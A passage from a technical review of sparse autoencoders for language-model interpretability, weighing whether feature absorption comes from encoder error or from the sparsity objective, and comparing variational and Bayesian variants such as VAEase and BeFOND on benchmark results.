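The baselines weaken this evidence. An NMSE of 1.499 means that the Pythia SAE reconstructs activations worse than a constant would, so it had a problem beyond ordinary encoder error, and almost any correction would have helped. The Gemma result is also extreme, with absorption falling from 0.923 to exactly zero. This could mean that refinement restored the missing first-letter latents, or that the latents no longer detect letters well enough for the test to register a failure. The accuracy of the first-letter classifiers would distinguish the two explanations.

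The comparison is also confounded because it changes both the sparsity rule and the inference method. ISTA uses an L1 penalty, but TopK and JumpReLU encoders are trained without one.

The rival explanation is that absorption lowers the training loss, so exact inference would not remove it. Chanin et al. trace absorption to hierarchical features, where one feature occurs only when a more general one does. A small example shows how this lowers the loss. Suppose (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents whatever else is specific to "short". Another S-word then gives the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). With λ = 0.2, the lowest losses are as follows.

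| Atoms | Loss for another S-word | Loss for "short" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.190 | 0.380 | 0.285 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.190 | 0.273 | 0.231 |

The first dictionary contains the two features separately, and "short" needs both latents. In the second dictionary, one latent represents "short" completely and the general latent stays off, which is absorption. These losses are calculated with the best possible codes, so amortization does not affect them. The training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 1 favors the second dictionary even more strongly, because the first cannot reconstruct "short" with one latent.

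Better inference can increase absorption in this example. A tied encoder with a threshold of 0.1 would activate both latents of the second dictionary on "short", so the general latent would still detect the S, whereas exact inference turns the general latent off.

Refinement can reduce absorption when the absorption is only partial. Suppose the second atom points along (0.5, 1), so that it contains half of the general feature. The best code for "short" then gives the general latent a value of 0.43. If a trained encoder outputs zero there, a few steps of ISTA would correct it. This could explain the improvements that Sun and colleagues found. Refinement can correct only the absorption caused by the encoder, because it leaves the atoms unchanged.

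Splitting has a similar explanation. *C²R* (2026) argues that L1 and TopK objectives score each input separately, so they cannot distinguish a single feature from a split one. Suppose two inputs contain the same feature with strength 1. If one latent represents it in both, the total L1 penalty is 2. If two latents with nearly the same atom each represent it in one input, the penalty is still 2. The paper adds a penalty computed across inputs, which takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared values and then adds the results for all latents. This penalty is 1.41 for the single latent and 2 for the split pair. It provably discourages splitting under a condition that held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 pairs of latents showing absorption.

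The two explanations predict different things. If amortization is the main cause, absorption should fall as the codes approach the optimum. If the objective is the main cause, it should stay about the same or rise. Several of Sun and colleagues' own results fit the second prediction:

- During training, the average excess loss fell while the failure scores got worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that a better average loss does not guarantee interpretable latents. That is right, but it also means that a shrinking amortization gap did not reduce the failures.
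- For a BatchTopK SAE, going from 5 to 50 ISTA steps cut the NMSE from 0.477 to 0.046, while the absorption rate went from 0.110 to 0.121.
- Absorption and splitting tended to increase with sparsity. A standard SAE late in training, under a strong penalty, had an absorption rate of 0.916.
- LocA-SAE had less absorption and splitting than ISTA refinement on Pythia, even though its reconstruction was much worse.

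LocA-SAE is weaker evidence for the amortization hypothesis than it seems. Eight linear encoders that each compute their own latents are equivalent to one linear encoder that computes all of them, because their weight matrices can be stacked. An ordinary SAE already has such an encoder. LocA-SAE instead makes latents compete within groups and adds fine-tuning. Its success therefore suggests that the sparsity rule matters.

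Chanin's comparison suggests the same thing. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, although they have an ordinary shared encoder and differ from BatchTopK SAEs in their training loss. Matching pursuit, which does more computation for each input, had the most. The change of objective helped and the stronger encoder did not, but neither comparison is decisive because the dictionaries differed.

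The case for blaming the encoder is stronger for dead latents. A ReLU latent that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it cannot recover without special measures. Matching pursuit can select an atom whenever it fits the residual, and Chanin found no dead latents in any matching-pursuit run, even though nothing in the training was meant to prevent them. Sun and colleagues also saw fewer dead latents after refinement. But a latent that was dead for most of training may have a poorly trained atom, and using it to reduce the error does not make it a meaningful feature. O'Neill and colleagues' MLP had twice the SAE's share of dead latents, so a more powerful encoder does not by itself solve the problem.

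On this evidence, the sparsity objective is more likely than encoder error to be the main cause of absorption and splitting, though encoder error may add to both. A cleaner test would train an L1 SAE and a sparse-coding model with the same penalty on the same activations, then measure absorption with each dictionary under both kinds of inference. O'Neill and colleagues trained almost the pair of models this test needs but did not measure absorption. Vafaii and colleagues describe the results of iterative inference on language models as mixed.

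### Claims that depend on the VAE comparison

The most directly supported claim is that a trained SAE's dictionary often allows better reconstructions than its encoder finds at a similar sparsity. Smith measured this with the dictionary fixed, as did Sun and colleagues. The claim does not depend on a probability model or on the comparison between SAEs and VAEs.

The idea that such an improvement yields more correct features comes from VAEs. When a VAE's decoder is fixed, a smaller amortization gap always means a smaller KL divergence from the true posterior, so "better inference" has a definite meaning. For an SAE, lower excess loss means only a lower value of the chosen objective. If that objective favours absorption, the code with the lowest loss can be less interpretable than one with a higher loss. Barin-Pacela and colleagues warn that wrong codes give wrong feature attributions, however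 good the reconstruction.

The VAE findings about encoder size and decoder adaptation also remain largely untested on language-model activations. O'Neill and colleagues used a larger encoder but let the dictionary change, as Cremer and colleagues did with VAEs. The closest evidence on adaptation is Smith's finding that dictionaries trained at one sparsity can work better at another.

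## Sparse autoencoders rebuilt with a real posterior

Some researchers have given SAEs a prior, a noise model and a distribution over codes for each input, all of which standard SAEs lack. The results so far suggest that a posterior alone doesn't improve an SAE. Adding one to a TopK SAE ruined its reconstructions, and the model with the best results, BeFOND, also has a new rule for learning its dictionary.

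The idea is older than the use of SAEs on language models. *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders* (Barello, Charles and Pillow, 2018) kept the linear decoder, overcomplete dictionary and sparse prior of Olshausen and Field's model and added a deep encoder that outputs a distribution over codes. The model was trained on image patches by maximizing an ELBO, whereas the original method used only the single best code for each patch. Geadah and colleagues later published a fuller version of this work. The VAE decomposition applies to such a model without reinterpretation.

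### Adding noise to a TopK SAE

Baker and Li tested a more direct construction that puts a VAE's encoder in front of TopK selection. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model draws a value from that Gaussian, keeps the k values largest in absolute value, and decodes them. The loss is the squared error plus β times the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior, with an auxiliary term that revives dead latents. If we count the selection step as part of the decoder and ignore the auxiliary term, this is an ordinary VAE, and for any positive β the loss is, up to scale and a constant, a negative ELBO with noise variance β/2.

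They hypothesized that noise would limit how much information each latent can carry. A latent whose mean varies across tokens with variance 1 can carry at most about 2.3 nats when σ is 0.1, and 0.35 nats when σ is 1. Small distinctions between nearly identical latents would disappear first, which might leave a dictionary of more general features.

With σ fixed at 1, as in the released code, the loss is the same as that of a TopK SAE with a quadratic penalty, but the two models at first gave different results when trained. Baker and Li traced the difference to five implementation details, such as the decoder's initial scale and the gradual introduction of the KL term. Once these details matched, the fraction of variance explained differed by only 0.0003 between the two models.

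The penalty did change how often the SAE used its latents. TopK selected 75 per cent of the latents at less than a tenth of the average rate without the penalty, and almost none that rarely with it, but variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.846. More even use does not make the features more general, because duplicating a latent also lowers the penalty. A component of size c has a penalty proportional to c² if one latent carries it, and to c²/2 if two latents with the same direction share it equally.

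Sampling lowered variance explained far more. When the encoder learned σ, variance explained fell to 0.329 at β = 0.0001 and to zero by β = 0.01. Removing the KL term raised it only from 0.329 to 0.351, recovering 3.9 per cent of the drop. Baker and Li attribute the other 96.1 per cent to sampling.

This happens because the noise is added before the selection. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the k-th largest value typically exceeds the next one by only 0.0001. The smallest σ that the code allows is about 0.05, and that much noise on both values makes the smaller one become the larger 49.9 per cent of the time.

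The noise selects latents from much further down the ranking, as well as exchanging latents of nearly equal value, which might do little harm. In one trained model with a starting σ of 0.22, 71 per cent of the selected latents were not among the 256 with the largest means, and 24 per cent had a mean of exactly zero and were selected only because of the noise. The table shows the effect of the starting noise. Overlap is the number of latents that two passes over the same token both select, divided by the number that either selects. It would be 0.067 for random TopK selections.

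| Starting σ | TopK: variance explained | TopK: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 269 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |

Because σ is learned, every TopK run could in principle have ended at the lowest noise level. Runs that started with more noise still reconstructed worse, so at least part of the drop in reconstruction quality is a training failure, not an unavoidable effect of having a posterior.

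JumpReLU had a different problem at high noise, where its learned thresholds missed the target of 256 active latents. When the number of active latents stayed close to the target, the overlap was always between 0.70 and 0.73, yet variance explained still rose as the noise fell. Unstable selection therefore does not explain that part of JumpReLU's loss, but noise in the values of the active latents may.

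A Gaussian prior also works poorly with TopK. In an ordinary VAE, a latent that isn't needed for an input can return to the prior, where its KL term is zero. A latent at the prior has a σ of 1, so under TopK its noise would often get it selected. Keeping it out of the selection requires low noise, and at σ = 0.05 the KL term is at least 2.5 nats per latent, or about 5,100 nats for a dictionary of 2,048.

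These experiments do not separate the failure into an approximation gap and an amortization gap. That would require Cremer and colleagues' procedure of fixing the decoder and searching for the best μ and σ for each activation. The evidence is also narrow, because Baker and Li used only a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and k = 256. An eighth of the dictionary is therefore active at once, which is dense for an SAE, and a sparser code might have a clearer cutoff for the noise to cross.

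They also scored one pair of larger checkpoints, trained on Pythia-70M with fixed variance, on two benchmarks of feature quality. After they adjusted for the number of live latents, the variational version scored better on one benchmark and the plain TopK SAE scored better on the other. The variational version therefore has worse reconstructions and no clear evidence of better features. For future models, they suggest putting the randomness in the choice of active latents, or using a prior that gives zero a positive probability.

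### Switching latents off in a VAE

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study unused latents in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, starting from the VAE. They argue that an ordinary VAE tends to settle on one set of active latents for all inputs, whereas an SAE can use different ones for different inputs.

For example, suppose that a latent has a unit-length atom, the decoder's noise variance is 0.01, and the latent does not help reconstruct the current input. If q returns to the prior, the latent's noise adds 1 to the expected squared error, which adds 50 nats to the loss. The best Gaussian instead keeps the mean at zero and shrinks σ to about 0.1, which adds 2.3 nats in total. Setting the decoder weight to zero avoids this added loss, but it also removes the latent for every other input. If a latent helps reconstruct only 1 per cent of inputs, it must reduce the loss by about 230 nats on each of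 them to offset what it adds on the rest.

They criticize the sparsity penalty in SAEs. An L1 penalty is relatively easy to minimize but can leave more latents active than necessary. Penalties that come closer to counting the active latents can create many poor local minima. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning, while a VAE can learn its noise variance along with its other parameters.

Their hybrid, VAEase, changes one step of a VAE. Before decoding, it multiplies each sampled value by a gate computed from the encoder's own standard deviation:

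$$\tilde z_j=(1-\sigma_j)\,z_j .$$

If an input does not need latent j, the encoder can set σⱼ to 1, which makes both the KL term and the value that reaches the decoder zero. If the input needs the latent, σⱼ is small and the value reaches the decoder almost unchanged. In the example above, switching the latent off now adds no KL penalty, and the atom remains available to other inputs.

Because of the gate, the decoder receives σ, which the encoder computed from x, so the model predicts x with the help of information about x. The loss bounds log p(x|σ), as in a VAE that conditions on side information, rather than log p(x). It includes no penalty for telling the decoder which latents are in use. Changing σ for an input also changes the evidence for that input, so the usual decomposition, which holds the evidence fixed while q varies, does not apply directly. Lu and colleagues state explicitly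 that they are borrowing parts of the VAE for sparse coding and are not building a generative model, so this is no objection to their method.

For data on a union of low-dimensional curved surfaces, the global minima of the VAEase loss provably recover certain forms of that structure, with different active latents for different surfaces. In a simple setting, the loss also provably has fewer local minima than a comparable SAE loss. Neither result guarantees that training reaches a global minimum.

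In the paper's experiments, VAEase estimated the dimensions of such surfaces better than SAEs, VAEs and diffusion models. On language-model activations, it gave sparser codes than SAEs and VAEs of equal capacity and reconstructed the activations at least as well. This makes its codes more efficient, but not necessarily its latents easier to interpret, because absorption also makes codes sparser without worsening reconstruction.

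### BeFOND's posterior

In BeFOND, the binary sparse-coding model from Vafaii and colleagues, the posterior covers only which latents are on. The model learns a prior probability πⱼ for each latent, and q gives the latent a probability rⱼ for the current input. With noise variance s² in every dimension, the free energy is

$$\mathcal F=\frac{\|x-Dr\|_2^2}{2s^2}+\sum_j\frac{r_j(1-r_j)\|D_j\|_2^2}{2s^2}+\beta\sum_j\mathrm{KL}(r_j\,\|\,\pi_j)+\text{constant},$$

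where KL(rⱼ‖πⱼ) compares the two on-off distributions. With β = 1 and a fixed prior, this is the negative ELBO. Every average in it has an exact formula, so BeFOND needs no samples, and the problem that Baker and Li found does not arise.

BeFOND has no encoder. For each input it starts from the prior and updates the log-odds uⱼ of every latent according to

$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=\frac{1}{s^2}\Big(D_j^\top x-\tfrac12\|D_j\|_2^2-\sum_{i\ne j}D_j^\top D_i\,r_i\Big)-\beta\,(u_j-u_{0,j}).$$

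The first term measures how well the atom matches the input, and the second corrects for the atom's length. The sum subtracts what other probable latents already explain. The last term pulls the log-odds back towards their prior value u₀,ⱼ.

In the rain and sprinkler example, suppose that both lawn and roof are wet, and that each update runs until the last term balances the rest. The first update raises the probability of rain from 0.10 to 0.97. It also raises the sprinkler's from 0.10 to 0.32, because the lawn is wet and the calculation still uses the low initial probability of rain. In the second update, rain accounts for the wet lawn, so the sprinkler's probability falls to 0.02. Further updates settle at 0.974 for rain and 0.020 for the sprinkler, which is the best factorized distribution. A single projection of the input cannot in general make this correction, by the theorem about explaining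 away.

In practice, Vafaii and colleagues use a version that departs from Bayes' rule. After each outer step, the new probabilities become the prior for the next step, even though the input is the same. If the updates were exact, each would multiply in the likelihood again, so the evidence would count T/β times after T steps. Suppose a latent has a prior probability of 0.1 and the input multiplies its odds of being on by nine. Under Bayes' rule, its posterior probability is 0.5. With ten steps and β = 1.5, the settings for the largest Gemma model, an isolated latent would instead end with odds of about 250,000 to 1 of being on.

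Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that this is not ordinary conditioning on one observation. BeFOND has a true posterior, but its practical output is therefore not meant to approximate it. The output could be a good sparse code and still have a large KL divergence from the posterior. On Gemma, they also set every probability of 0.5 or less to zero before scoring the latents, which discards much of the uncertainty that distinguishes a posterior from a code.

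### Where BeFOND's gains come from

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Under ordinary gradient descent, the less often an atom's latent is active, the smaller the atom's average update. In the synthetic benchmark described below, the most common features are active on 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest on 0.05 per cent, an 800-fold difference. BeFOND instead uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the model's distribution. For the dictionary, it divides the update by a matrix of how often latents are active and how often they are active together. Vafaii and colleagues prove that rare and common atoms then learn at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and the prior matches the average posterior in these frequencies.

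The benchmark, SynthSAEBench, has 16,384 known features, some of them correlated, in 768 dimensions. The table gives the average alignment of learned atoms with true ones and the F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of features. "Retuned" means that the recipe used a different sparsity target and extra measures against dead latents. Each retuned result comes from one seed, and the others are averages over three.

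| Method | Alignment of atoms | F1 on rare features |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.298 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.812 | 0.585 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| Mean-field | 0.784 | 0.726 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 |

The most informative comparison is with the mean-field baseline, which, like BeFOND, fits a factorized posterior by repeated updates for each input, but learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimizer. All three retuned SAEs learned better dictionaries than this baseline, although they have ordinary shared encoders and no posterior. Matching pursuit, which refines each code but also has no posterior, did better than the baseline too. In a harder test with 256 dimensions and 4,096 latents, the mean-field baseline's alignment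 fell to 0.47, below the 0.58 of a plain L1 SAE.

The results on Gemma-2-2B are similar. Vafaii and colleagues trained each method on 50 million tokens of layer-12 activations, rescaled to have equal variance in all directions. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering its other attributes. Its score is the mean of success at changing the target attribute (cause) and success at preserving the others (isolation). The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents, averaged over 113 tasks. The model in every row has about 524,000 latents.

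| Method | RAVEL | Cause | Isolation | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.748 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.817 |

BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is large compared with the variation between seeds, and it held at every dictionary size tested. BeFOND also beat a released JumpReLU SAE of the same size, which scored 0.756 after training on 8 billion tokens. Its lead in probing is much smaller, and close to zero with five latents. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

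The mean-field baseline scored lowest in every column, so BeFOND's lead can't come from having a posterior and optimizing it for each input. However, mean-field inference may be able to do better than this baseline. Its training needed safeguards that skipped some batches with very poor ELBOs, and its RAVEL score varied far more between seeds than BeFOND's. With 131,000 latents, the baseline scored 0.734, much closer to BatchTopK's 0.751.

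Ablations on synthetic data suggest that the learning rule accounts for part of the gain. BeFOND reached an alignment of 0.500 after 1,000 updates, while two versions that trained the dictionary with ordinary gradients were still below that after 100,000. Each version was tuned separately, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Inference also affects alignment. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between latents in the 256-dimensional test, alignment was 0.281. Restoring just the interactions that suppress other latents raised it to 0.686. Without interactions, each probability depends on the input through a single projection, so this compares single-projection inference with explaining away. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the projection comes straight from the dictionary, while an SAE can train its encoder weights separately.

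On Gemma, probing accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps, while RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps. Each step also counts the same evidence again, so neither trend shows how a more accurate posterior would affect these scores.

### The approximation gap from independent latents

Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that BeFOND's factorized q creates an approximation gap, and they suggest adding interactions between pairs of latents. They appear to measure the gap only in the rain and sprinkler example, which has two latents and a gap of 0.0085 nats. They don't report the gap for the synthetic benchmark or for Gemma.

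The gap can be much larger when latents are close substitutes. Suppose that two latents have the same atom and the same prior probability, and the input clearly contains that atom once. The posterior gives probability one half to each latent being on alone. A factorized distribution that gave each latent probability one half would also put a quarter of its probability on both being on and a quarter on neither, both of which fit the input badly. The best factorized distribution therefore puts nearly all its probability on one latent being on alone, although the posterior gives that outcome only one half. The resulting gap is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a hundred such pairs would contribute 69 nats. Large SAE dictionaries often contain near-duplicates, so this case matters in practice.

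Measuring the gap requires log p(x), and computing that means summing over all combinations of latents. With 20 latents there are about a million combinations, so a computer can calculate the sum exactly. With 524,000 latents, we would need estimators like those Cremer and colleagues used on VAEs, and these might be too loose to help.

### Ordinary SAEs and borrowed posteriors

One could try to transfer these ideas by freezing an ordinary SAE's dictionary and attaching BeFOND's prior and noise model to it, but the result would depend on numbers that the SAE does not supply, such as the noise variance s². For example, an isolated latent could have a unit-length atom and a prior probability of 0.01, with an activation whose projection on the atom is 0.6. The posterior probability that the latent is on is then 0.03 if s² is 0.1 and 0.996 if s² is 0.01. The SAE's training is compatible with both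 values of s², so neither posterior can show whether its encoder was right about this latent.

An ordinary SAE also encodes how strongly a latent is active, which BeFOND's posterior does not. A TopK or L1 code can therefore be far from BeFOND's probabilities and still solve its own objective well. BeFOND's lead on RAVEL does not measure BatchTopK's amortization gap, because the two methods differ in their latents, dictionaries and learning rules as well as in inference.

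An amortization gap in the strict sense could be measured for BeFOND on language-model activations. One could fix its dictionary and prior, run the updates to convergence without replacing the prior, and train a single-projection encoder to output the same kind of probabilities. With β = 1, the difference in free energy between the encoder's output and the converged updates would be the gap in nats, provided the updates had found the best factorized distribution. That number would apply only to BeFOND's dictionary. An ordinary SAE's dictionary is trained together with a shared encoder, and if it adapts to that encoder, as VAE decoders adapt to theirs, the same measurement could give a smaller gap.
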